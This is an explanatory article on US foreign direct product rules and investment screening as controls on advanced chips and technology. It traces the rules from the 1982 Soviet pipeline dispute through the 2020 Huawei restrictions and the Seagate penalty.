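# Foreign direct product rules and foreign investment screening as controls on advanced technology

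## How a government controls technology made or owned abroad

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may have them and on what terms. Traditionally, they apply at the border. A company that wants to ship a controlled machine abroad applies for a licence, and officials grant or refuse it after reviewing the buyer and the intended use. Investment screening is a separate body of law under which a government reviews purchases of companies, or of stakes in them, for national security risks.

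AI has made both kinds of control more important, because no country produces an advanced AI processor alone. Usually an American company designs the chip, a factory in Taiwan fabricates it on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and a South Korean company supplies the memory. Many of these processors never pass through an American port, so to keep them out of China, the US government needs jurisdiction over goods that foreigners make and sell abroad. It has come to rely mainly on the foreign direct product (FDP) rule, under which a product falls within American jurisdiction because someone used American technology to make it. The idea was already at issue in a 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, and in October 2025 China wrote a rule of the same type for rare earths.

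### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules on civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. *Part 734* of the regulations defines the basic terms and sets the scope of the rules.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as emailing a blueprint to a foreign buyer. A reexport occurs when an item under American jurisdiction moves from one foreign country to another, for instance when a German owner sells an American machine to a buyer in Vietnam. An in-country transfer occurs when an item stays in the same foreign country but its user or use changes, as when a Malaysian company passes its American servers to another company in Malaysia.

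A deemed export occurs when a company inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Even a conversation can be a release, and so can a look at the equipment if it reveals something controlled. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among its examples.

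BIS claims no jurisdiction over published technology and software, with a few exceptions such as some encryption code. It also claims none over the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A published paper on chip design can therefore be shared abroad freely, but sharing an unpublished process recipe from a chip factory may be restricted.

For everything else, the starting point is the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit is a broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter after it is the type of item, such as A for finished goods and components, B for the equipment that makes or tests them, D for software, and E for technology. For example, 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and some memory, 3B001 covers machines for making chips, and 3E001 covers the know-how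 behind many of the listed electronics. Items that fall under the EAR but are not on the list are classified as EAR99.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign people and organisations to whom exports need a licence, often even for ordinary goods. Some entries carry a footnote designation, which applies a particular FDP rule to that party.

An item is "subject to the EAR" when it is within American export jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a licence. News coverage often confuses the two. An American pencil is subject to the EAR anywhere in the world, but its owner can send it almost anywhere without a licence. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use. Even when these factors call for a licence, a standing licence exception may apply.

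### Two ways past a border control

An American firm might lawfully sell an etching machine, which carves circuit patterns into silicon, to a factory in Taiwan. BIS could block that export. If it doesn't, the factory uses the machine to make chips, which a Taiwanese seller ships to a Chinese buyer. The chips are new goods of Taiwanese origin, perhaps without any American parts, so a control that covers only American goods would not apply to them. To prevent the sale to the Chinese buyer, BIS would have had to block the machine's export years earlier, which would also have prevented all the unobjectionable business the factory does with it.

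A foreign investor can also gain control of technology by buying the company that holds it, which leaves even less for a customs officer to inspect. If the investor acquires the firm that designs the etching machine, the drawings and engineers can stay where they are while control over them passes abroad. BIS counts a transfer of ownership or control as an export only for spacecraft.

Export law still gives the home government some control after such a purchase. The new owner needs a licence to show its foreign engineers drawings that are controlled for their country. But it needs no licence to redirect the firm's research or to stop supplying a customer that the government depends on. The firm's most valuable technology may also be too new to be on a control list.

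### The foreign direct product test

The United States uses a family of FDP rules to control technology made abroad. BIS brought four of them together in one section of the regulations in *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022). By April 2026 that section had grown to eleven headings. In November 2026 BIS removed the heading on AI model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rules differ considerably in detail, but a lawyer can work through any of them in the same order.

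Each foreign direct product rule specifies certain technology or software, usually by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item meets the rule's product condition if it is the "direct product" of that technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of using technology or software, which can be a physical thing, a process or a service.

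A direct product is the immediate product of a technology or piece of software. When an engineer lays out a chip with listed American software, the finished layout is a direct product of that software. An etching machine designed with American technology is a direct product of that technology, but a chip made on the machine is one step removed.

BIS covers that further step with an alternative condition. A foreign item also qualifies if it comes from a complete plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself a direct product of the specified technology. The regulation defines a major component as any equipment in a plant outside the United States that is "essential to the 'production' of an item", including testing equipment. Production runs from product engineering through manufacture and assembly to inspection and quality assurance, and BIS has said it regards any equipment involved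 in any of those stages as essential.

Together, these definitions are very broad. A modern chip factory holds hundreds of machines, and one American-designed tester at the end of the line is enough to meet the definitions. Under most of the newer rules, the tester can be made abroad, as long as it is based on American technology with one of the specified codes. The technology does not have to be sensitive, either. The rules on chips and computers name about two dozen codes, and some cover know-how that an American company could send to most countries without a licence.

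**What came out?** Some of the rules cover any product at all. Others cover only products with particular ECCNs.

A foreign direct product rule may apply to items going to a group of countries, to a party whose Entity List entry has a particular footnote, or for a particular use, such as a supercomputer in China.

Most foreign direct product rules apply only if there is "knowledge" that the product is headed for the destination, user or use in question. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, not only certainty. Officials may infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided learning the facts.

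The combinations give rules of very different width, as a selection from BIS shows.

| FDP rule | Product that came out | Where or to whom | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Items on the control list for national security reasons | A group of countries that includes China and Russia, and embargoed countries | No |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | Deals involving a party with that mark, or inputs to what it makes or buys | Yes |
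| Supercomputer | Any item | A supercomputer in China or Macau | Yes |
| Chipmaking equipment | Specified machines | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Yes |
| Advanced computing | Advanced AI chips, computers built around them, related technology | Anywhere in the world | Yes |

The advanced computing rule kept its worldwide reach when BIS rewrote it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule covers every destination, the condition of knowing where a chip is going excludes almost nothing. The footnote 1 rule, which BIS built around the Chinese company Huawei, has a two-part test, and one part is knowledge of the customer.

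This is difficult in practice because the factory knows which machines it used but may not know who will end up with the chip, and the distributor who knows the customer does not know how the chip was made. BIS offers a model certificate to help with this. A supplier signs it to confirm that its product would be subject to the EAR if a later sale fell within one of the FDP rules, and the next company in the chain can rely on that when it checks its own buyer. The certificate is voluntary and does not excuse anyone from making further checks.

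**Is a licence required?** The steps above determine only whether the government has jurisdiction. The need for a licence is a separate question that comes after them.

### One chip, two tests

The EAR have another, simpler way of covering foreign goods, the de minimis rule. It makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR when controlled American content exceeds a set share of the item's value:

share = 100 × (value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made item)

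BIS sets the threshold for controlled American content at 25 percent of a product's value for most destinations and at 10 percent for a few embargoed or terrorism-designated ones, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The share is the fair market price of the controlled content in the country of manufacture divided by the fair market price of the finished product in the country of sale. Content counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence to go to the product's destination, so the same product can have a high share for one country and a share of zero for another.

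A foreign-made server might sell for $10,000 and contain $2,000 worth of American parts, all of which would need a licence wherever the server is going. The share is then 20 percent, and the server is subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran but not if it is going to a country such as Vietnam. With $3,000 of such parts, the share is 30 percent and the server is subject to the EAR for both destinations.

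BIS allows no de minimis share for some items. For example, a foreign product containing certain American military components is subject to the EAR, however small their share, if it is going to a country under a US arms embargo.

A chip made in Taiwan with no American parts, on a line that includes the American-designed etching machine, has an American share of zero under the de minimis rule. The share would be zero even if every machine in the factory were American. The etching machine does not count because BIS treats something as incorporated in a product only if it is essential to the product's functioning, customarily sold with it and reexported with it, and the machine stays in the factory. The know-how does not count either, because the guidelines for the calculation expressly exclude technology and source code used to design or produce a physical product.

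The FDP test can give the opposite result for the same chip. The etching machine is essential to production and is a direct product of American technology. Assuming that technology has one of the specified codes, the chip meets the condition on inputs. The result then depends on the type of chip and the buyer.

Suppose the product is a cheap controller for washing machines. The advanced computing rule does not cover this kind of product. The footnote 1 rule covers any product, so whether it applies depends on the buyer. Controllers sold to a German appliance maker are outside the EAR, but if the Taiwanese seller knows that the customer is a party with the footnote 1 mark, they are subject to the EAR and the seller needs a licence.

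Suppose instead that the line is turning out data-centre processors of the 3A090 class. The advanced computing rule covers these worldwide, so even a sale to Germany is subject to the EAR. It does not follow that the sale needs a licence. Before the changes of November 2026, by the account in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for such chips for about 40 countries, and anywhere in the world for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Germany is not one of the 40. A German firm buying for its own use could have the processors without a licence on account of destination, while the German subsidiary of a Chinese group could not. (BIS attaches further conditions to who designed the chip and who rents time on it, and these can still bring in a licence.)

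| The Taiwanese chip | De minimis test | FDP test | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, sold to a German appliance maker | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | No |
| Controller, knowingly sold to a footnote 1 party | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR | Yes |
| AI processor, sold to a German firm for its own use | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR | Not on account of destination |
| AI processor, sold to a company in China | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR | Yes |

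The de minimis test depends on what a product contains, while the FDP test depends on how it was made. A foreign manufacturer can avoid the de minimis rule by replacing American parts with Japanese or European ones until the American share falls below 25 percent, and it may not have to change its factory. To avoid an FDP rule, it would have to replace every covered machine on the production line. That is currently difficult in chipmaking because American companies are leading suppliers of several kinds of essential tool. The FDP rule's strength depends on that market position as much as on legal drafting, and the rule would lose much of its force if foreign toolmakers caught up.

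Other governments object to this same breadth. A Taiwanese or Dutch company may be subject to US rules on a sale between two foreign countries because of one machine. BIS is explicit that complying with either the EAR or foreign law relieves nobody of obligations under the other. When another state passes a blocking law, which forbids or penalises compliance with a foreign country's extraterritorial measures, a company can be unable to obey both countries' laws.

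### Screening investment

Investment screening addresses the purchase of the company itself. In inbound screening, a government reviews foreign investment in domestic companies or assets, such as a Chinese offer for the American firm that designs the etching machine. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews in the United States.

Outbound screening covers investments by domestic investors in foreign companies. An American fund that buys shares in a Chinese chip designer sends no item abroad, so ordinary export controls do not apply. But the Chinese company gets capital, and often business contacts and management advice. Inbound screening is long established, while outbound screening is much newer among Western governments and usually covers only a few technologies and countries.

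Governments review inbound investments that give the investor a certain degree of ownership or influence, and the threshold varies by country. Control of the target company is the clearest case, and an investor can have control without holding a majority of the shares. Britain requires investors in designated sectors to give notice before they pass 25 percent of the shares or votes. American law can cover a much smaller stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake brings a board seat or access to non-public technical information. The reasoning is that a minority investor who can read the design files has obtained most of what an export control would have withheld. Outbound rules depend more on what the foreign company does, and they can apply to a joint venture or a new plant as well as to a purchase of shares.

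A government reviewing a deal can clear it, block it, or allow it on conditions set out in a mitigation agreement, which might bar the new owner's staff from certain laboratories or limit their access to technical data. If the parties have already completed the deal, the government can order them to unwind it, usually by making the buyer sell. Outbound programmes do not always involve a decision on each deal, because a government can prohibit some classes of investment and require notice of others.

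Reversing a completed deal is the weakest of these remedies for protecting technology. Refusing an export licence keeps the item in the country, but a forced sale makes the buyer give up its shares and cannot undo what its engineers have already learned. This is a major reason to require notice before a deal closes.

Congress defined the "critical technologies" that bring American companies under closer investment review largely by reference to the export control lists, including many entries on the Commerce Control List. In many cases the parties must notify CFIUS in advance if the American company would need a licence to export its technology to the foreign investor.

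## The Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982 and the legal basis for controls abroad

The FDP rule began as a Cold War measure. According to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign Produced Items*, the original version dates from May 1959 and took its recent form in April 1996. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) gives the same year, citing Akin Gump. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026) also gives 1959. The year seems right, although all three sources are modern commentaries.

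By the early 1980s the foreign direct product rule depended largely on written assurances from foreign recipients. Before certain technical data could leave the United States, the recipient had to promise that neither the data nor products made with it would go to particular countries. In June 1982 President Reagan extended controls on oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union beyond the cases covered by such assurances, and Britain and France moved to stop their companies from obeying.

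### The pipeline controls

The dispute began after Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, and at the end of the month he barred exports to the Soviet Union of American equipment and technology for transmitting and refining oil and gas. His main target was a 3,500-mile pipeline that would carry gas from northern Siberia to Western Europe.

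*Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow 1983) describes a gap in the ban. European manufacturers were building the turbines for the pipeline's compressor stations with General Electric rotors. The ban stopped further rotor shipments, but companies in Britain and Italy already had some, and Alsthom-Atlantique in France had a licence from General Electric to make its own.

American officials had been arguing since the winter about whether to extend the December 1981 sanctions to foreign subsidiaries and licensees. A secret government paper of February, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), records their positions. Commerce Department specialists thought the extension was necessary to delay or block the pipeline. The State Department opposed it, partly because it considered the legal authority over licensees "murky". The Treasury worried that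 court rulings in allied countries could make the controls unenforceable.

Reagan extended the ban on 18 June and said the aim was reconciliation in Poland (Reagan Library, 1982). Four days later, the Commerce Department issued regulations that required American permission for three kinds of sale to the Soviet Union. Foreign companies under American ownership or control needed permission to sell oil and gas equipment, even if it had no American content. So did anyone re-exporting American-made equipment, and foreign companies selling equipment they had made with American technical data.

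The restriction on equipment made with American data was a foreign direct product rule. It applied to companies that had given a written assurance or agreed by contract to follow American export rules. It also applied to companies that only paid royalties to an American firm for the data, no matter when the data had left the United States. A manufacturer could therefore break the rule by delivering equipment under a Soviet contract signed before sanctions were announced, even if it had bought its licence years earlier.

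### Orders and counter-orders

The Commerce Department estimated that the June rules affected about 13 licensees and 7 foreign subsidiaries. By Perlow's account, the contracts at stake included one worth $700 million for Nuovo Pignone of Italy and one worth $104 million for John Brown of Britain. AEG-Kanis, part of a struggling West German group, stood to lose 650 million marks, which put more than 1,000 jobs at risk.

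Britain responded by using a blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets a minister forbid British companies to comply with foreign trade measures. The United Kingdom's *Statement and Order Concerning the American Export Embargo* (1982) applied the Act to the American export regulations.

On 23 August the French government served a requisition order on Dresser-France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, directing it to perform its contract by finishing and delivering its compressors. Three days later French police supervised the loading of the compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. The same afternoon the US Commerce Department issued a temporary denial order, barring Dresser-France from any transaction in goods or technical data from the United States. The department also penalised other companies as they prepared to ship. The International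 Trade Administration's *Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) covers companies in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain.

Reagan soon limited the denial orders to oil and gas equipment and technology. His officials feared that a complete ban would badly damage John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and embarrass Margaret Thatcher. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated lost sales at $75 million to $600 million over three years for each of four European companies, and at about $600 million for American companies. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that an attempt in Congress to overturn the controls failed in September.

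The dispute ended through diplomacy. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the controls and announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans to curb credit to the Soviet Union and forgo new purchases of its gas while they studied alternatives. Three hours later the French foreign ministry declared that France was not a party to the agreement. The French held that the controls were illegal and that the Americans should drop them without getting anything in return. Voetelink calls the European challenge successful, which fairly describes the outcome. But the withdrawal made the pending American lawsuits moot, so the dispute set no American precedent on whether the controls were lawful.

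### The ruling in The Hague

In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), decided on 17 September, a Dutch district court concluded that international law did not allow the American president to enforce the embargo against a Dutch company under American ownership. The company, Sensor Nederland, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones (instruments that detect vibrations in the ground) to a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the delivery terms listed the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver, citing the embargo, and the buyer sued. The court ordered Sensor to deliver.

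The court started from the position that a state may not generally regulate conduct outside its borders, and then looked for an exception. Most domestic courts take a similar approach, according to *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, van der Wilt and Santos Vara, 2018). They have tended not to follow the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court treated a claim of jurisdiction as lawful unless some rule prohibited it. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations*, a formal protest from August 1982, discusses many of the same issues.

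Sensor was selling from the Netherlands to a French buyer, so no part of the sale took place on United States territory. Territorial jurisdiction was slightly harder to rule out for licensees, because their technology had come from the United States. On that point, the European Communities cited rulings from Hong Kong and Antwerp that American jurisdiction does not follow American goods once they have been unloaded in another country.

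A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, and the United States counted a foreign subsidiary as American if Americans owned or controlled it. But in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice had emphasized where a company is incorporated and has its registered office. Sensor was Dutch by that test, so the district court in The Hague rejected nationality as a basis for the American controls.

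The protective principle allows a state to act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or the working of its government, such as espionage or the counterfeiting of its currency. This argument was difficult for the United States to make because it had issued the regulations under the foreign policy section of the Export Administration Act of 1979 rather than its national security section. The court held that a foreign policy interest was not enough.

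The effects doctrine, which American courts developed in antitrust cases, allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects on its territory. The court could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had such an effect in the United States. Any harm to the United States from the pipeline enriching an adversary would be indirect, and a doctrine broad enough to include it would cover almost any trade with a hostile country.

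The case concerned a subsidiary selling goods that were not American, so the court did not have to decide whether American jurisdiction extends to goods made abroad with American technology, which is the question the FDP rules raise.

### Whether technology can have a nationality

The European Communities replied in 1982, "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". They knew of no rule of international law that gave a state jurisdiction over people abroad because of the technology they were using. They also rejected the argument that foreign licensees had consented to American jurisdiction. Even if a licensee had promised to follow American export rules, they said, a private contract could not expand the American government's powers or remove the right of the licensee's own government to object.

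Even Voetelink, who defends the FDP rules, agrees that an object cannot have a nationality. He bases his case for the rules on the protective principle. If a foreign factory uses sensitive American technology to make something that an adversary could use against the United States, the danger to American security is enough of a connection to justify jurisdiction. He finds that BIS has justified each of its recent FDP rules at least partly on national security grounds, and suggests it may have learned to do this from the pipeline case. He concedes that AI chips are very different from the principle's usual subjects, such as espionage and counterfeiting, but thinks China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use makes the argument conceivable. He still thinks the United States should explain better how each rule protects it.

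Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, is more doubtful. He finds that none of the traditional bases for jurisdiction, including the protective principle, fits the FDP rules. Those bases are only accepted examples of a broader requirement, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and he is not sure that the origin of technology qualifies. However, customary law also depends on what states do and accept. Dodge points out that America's allies protested in 1982, but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the chip rules of October 2022. This contrast is probably the best argument that the law has moved in America's favour, but it is not a secure one, since a government may keep quiet about a legal claim simply because it likes the policy or cannot risk a quarrel.

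Teter accepts that national security can justify a narrow FDP rule but objects to rules that cover any product sold to a marked party on the Entity List. BIS lets most of these goods go almost anywhere else, she argues, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they are dangerous. She also sees bad faith in the decision to suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of a bargain over Chinese rare earths. The bargain is weaker evidence than she suggests, since rare earths have military uses and a government can reasonably trade one security interest for another. Her point about ordinary goods is stronger, because the protective principle supports a rule about advanced processors much better than one about every product a listed company might buy.

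Chinese scholars have followed this debate closely. *反思出口管制法域外适用* (2024), an article on the reach of export control law, cites Ryngaert for the view that existing principles of jurisdiction cannot justify the American measures. But the article itself focuses on how far such jurisdiction should extend, with the aim of supporting a workable Chinese approach.

### The authority in American law

BIS now acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the president control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether by Americans or foreigners. The 1979 Act used similar words, and Perlow noted at the time that Congress had not defined which persons they covered.

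Teter reads the phrase as a limit. In her view Congress gave BIS power over items already within American jurisdiction, and did not invite it to create more. She relies on a canon of interpretation from 1804, under which American courts prefer a reading of an ambiguous statute that does not violate international law. Voetelink disagrees about the domestic position. He thinks Congress clearly intended its export laws to apply abroad, and that the FDP rules are therefore permissible under American law. (The word "items" causes a separate difficulty for rented computing, where the customer may never receive one.)

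BIS can make these rules quickly because section 1762 of ECRA exempts it from the usual duties to invite public comment and to delay a rule's effective date. In November 2026, BIS used the exemption to extend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 and did not consider public comments, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The National Academies trace the broad exemption from public comment to the export control law of 1949.

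Companies have little recourse in court. ECRA largely rules out ordinary challenges to agency action, although a company can seek review of a civil penalty or of the loss of its export privileges. To get that review, it would first have to break the rule, which few would risk. A company can also claim that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, but it must show that BIS plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition. In a 2022 case brought by FedEx, a federal appeals court likened such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass. The same court read the power to add parties to the Entity List very broadly in a case that year about a Chinese textile company.

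Congress has removed most of the legal doubt for Iran. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an Iran foreign direct product rule in response to the use of Iranian drones in the war in Ukraine. In April 2024 Congress passed the No Technology for Terror Act, which put certain foreign-made goods bound for Iran under the Export Administration Regulations by statute. The bureau's *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024) implemented the act from 23 July. The 2023 rule covered goods made with American technology or software for electronics, computers, telecommunications and navigation, and the new rule adds sensors and lasers, marine technology and aerospace. It also covers goods when the exporter knows that the Iranian government is a party to the transaction, for instance as buyer or end user, and it exempts basic food and medicine from the licence requirement.

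American courts apply a clear statute even where it conflicts with international law, so a challenge to the Iran rule would have little legal basis. The Act's implications for the other FDP rules are less obvious. BIS could argue that Congress knew of those rules and chose to build on them. A challenger could answer that Congress knows how to claim jurisdiction over foreign-made goods and has not done so for China in ECRA.

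### Outside courts and the pressure to comply

Foreign governments would also struggle to get a binding decision. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s and is unlikely to consent to a case about export controls.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has compulsory jurisdiction over its members, but its main treaty on goods contains a security exception. A member may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as trade in arms or an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that WTO panels may not review such a decision. A panel disagreed in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that members define their own security interests but must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest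 as a security one.

The exception therefore gives governments broad, though perhaps not unlimited, discretion. A state that loses a case can also suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because the United States has blocked appointments to it. But the exception only excuses breaches of trade commitments, so an American victory under it would not establish that the United States has jurisdiction over a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one.

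Companies mostly comply without waiting for the legal question to be settled. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and in 2023 Seagate, a disk drive maker incorporated in Ireland, agreed to pay about $300 million over sales to Huawei. A foreign manufacturer that relies on American suppliers may fear a denial order more than a fine. The US government can enforce such an order without a foreign court by forbidding American companies to supply the offender. A chip factory could lose its design software, spare parts and machine servicing.

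That threat also has a stronger legal basis than the rule it enforces. Dodge, discussing financial sanctions, cites the view that international law gives foreigners no right of access to the American economy. By the same reasoning, the United States may be free to withhold its own goods from a company that disobeys a rule the United States had no right to impose. The European Communities objected to that kind of pressure in 1982 but could not prevent it. Teter identifies the main exception as a manufacturer that is hard to punish because it already has all the American technology it needs and owns nothing within American reach. She expects overly broad rules to push more companies towards that position, and notes that China has already begun to retaliate with controls of its own.

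The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, does not protect European companies from the EAR. It forbids them to comply with certain foreign laws and, as Hemler explains, bars recognition of foreign judgments and administrative decisions that give effect to those laws. But it applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which are American sanctions measures on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission could propose adding the EAR, much as it updated the annex for Iran sanctions in 2018. A Dutch or German manufacturer would then be in much the same position as Dresser-France, with its own government forbidding it to comply and the American government able to cut off its supplies.

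## Huawei in 2020: a rule aimed at one company

In 2020 Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and, for a few months, of smartphones. BIS wrote two rules that year that applied to this one customer wherever it was buying, whereas the pipeline controls of 1982 had covered one kind of equipment bound for one country. By August the rules covered nearly everything a modern electronics factory could sell to Huawei.

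### Why the 2019 listing did not stop the chips

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It cited a federal indictment that accused Huawei and an Iranian affiliate of conspiring to obstruct the enforcement of American sanctions. From then on, suppliers needed a licence to send Huawei almost anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

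But many of Huawei's most important chips were not subject to the EAR. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors for its phones with software from American companies such as Cadence or Synopsys, according to TechCentral. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, then made them partly with American equipment. Neither the software nor the equipment counted as American content under the de minimis rule.

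The FDP rule of the time did not cover ordinary phone processors either, because they were not under national security controls. The rule covered a foreign product only if both the product and the American technology behind it were under such controls, as the National Law Review's *New BIS Changes to EAR Direct Product Rule to Tighten Supply Chain* explains. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2022) traces the 2020 rules to American officials' concern about this gap.

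### Two rules in three months

On 15 May 2020 BIS introduced an FDP rule for parties marked with footnote 1 on the Entity List, and it applied that footnote to Huawei and 114 foreign affiliates. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), dropped the old conditions on the product's classification and destination. It listed sixteen codes for American technology and software, half of which carry only light controls.

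The May rule covered two kinds of foreign-made item. The first was an item that Huawei had produced or developed with the listed technology or software, such as a chip layout that HiSilicon drew with American design software. The second was an item that a foreign factory made from a Huawei design, using equipment based on the listed technology. In both cases, the rule applied only if the seller knew that the item was destined for Huawei.

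Huawei could therefore still buy chips that other companies had designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that option on 17 August with its rule *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

| Clause | May 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct product of listed technology or software | Only if Huawei produced or developed the item | Any item |
| Product of a factory or essential equipment based on listed technology | Only if the item comes from Huawei's technology or software | Any item, whoever designed it |
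| What the seller must know | The item is destined for Huawei | Huawei is a party to the deal, or the item will go into, or help make or develop, something Huawei makes, buys or orders |
| Wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) | Not mentioned | Covered, finished or unfinished |
| Licence applications | Presumption of denial | Case by case if the item supports only 4G or older networks and devices, otherwise presumption of denial |

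Public comments had persuaded BIS that the May rule was too easy to avoid and too hard to apply. American-made chips already needed a licence, so foreign companies could win orders that their American competitors had to refuse. Manufacturers also complained that several companies often contribute to one chip design, making it hard to tell whether a design was Huawei's. BIS addressed both complaints by dropping the design test. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) presents the change as treating foreign chips like comparable American ones, and accuses Huawei of working through third parties.

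An industry association asked BIS to exempt products made on much older processes, such as power amplifiers and switches. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction, as it did for American goods. Teter's objection to rules on ordinary goods applies especially strongly here.

### One Kirin and one off-the-shelf chip

Suppose TSMC makes two phone processors on the same line, using American-designed etching machines. HiSilicon designed one, a Kirin, and a Taiwanese company designed the other for any phone maker that wants it.

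Before May 2020, Huawei could buy both the Kirin and the off-the-shelf chip without an American licence. Under the May rule, TSMC needed a licence to deliver the Kirin because it used covered equipment to make a Huawei design and knew who the customer was. The rule did not cover the off-the-shelf chip, even if Huawei bought it directly, because Huawei had no part in its design. TSMC may have read the rule this way. Gizchina's *TSMC confirms that it has not received orders from Huawei* (2020) reports that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in July that the company's halt did not extend to "standard products", although he did not define the term.

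The August rule made no practical difference to the Kirin, but the off-the-shelf chip now needed a licence if Huawei bought it, or if a contractor bought it for a phone that Huawei had ordered. The unfinished wafer could need a licence too. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that if TSMC knows Huawei is a party to the sale of the finished chip, it may not ship the wafer to the company that completes the chip until one of them has a licence.

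### The suppliers stop

Both rules gave suppliers until 14 September to deliver certain goods already in production. This gave Huawei a last chance to add to the stocks it had been building since before the May rule. Its inventories had grown by about 73 percent during 2019, to 167 billion yuan.

TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May and planned no shipments after 14 September, even though Huawei was its second-largest customer (Caixin, *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions*, 2020). TSMC could afford to comply, since its second-quarter revenue was up 28.9 percent. Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's consumer business, said in August that production of its high-end Kirin chips would end on 15 September and called this "a huge loss for us" (Fortune, 2020).

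Many other suppliers stopped shipping to Huawei or applied for licences. Micron, an American memory maker, halted shipments on 14 September, and the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics stopped the next day. SK Hynix of South Korea applied for a licence. These suppliers' responses show how much the August change mattered, because they were not making chips to Huawei's designs.

### Seagate's disk drives

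Only three companies could make hard disk drives, and two of them, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, announced on 14 September that it did not think it needed a licence. Its disk drive sales to Huawei grew from less than $400 million in 2019 to more than $600 million in 2020.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* covers 7,420,496 drives, worth about $1.1 billion, that went to Huawei or were part of deals involving it between August 2020 and September 2021. BIS counted 429 violations.

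Seagate and BIS disagreed over how far back in the manufacturing process a company had to look. A source described both positions to Reuters, whose report Free Malaysia Today carried as *US says Seagate may have flouted laws with Huawei deals* (2022). Seagate argued that its drives, made in China and Thailand, were not the direct product of American semiconductor technology or of equipment based on it. BIS held that the rule applied if such equipment had helped to make any component of a drive, however early in the process, and that Seagate had wrongly considered only the last stage of manufacturing.

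The order describes machines that worked mainly on parts of the drives. One was a laser system that inspected disk surfaces for tiny pits, bumps and particles. Others etched and deposited thin layers of material to make the heads that read and write data. BIS classified them all under 3B992 and found that they were direct products of American technology under 3E991, one of the lightly controlled codes. That was enough to bring the finished drives within American jurisdiction, even though they were not chips and had too little American content to be covered under the de minimis rule.

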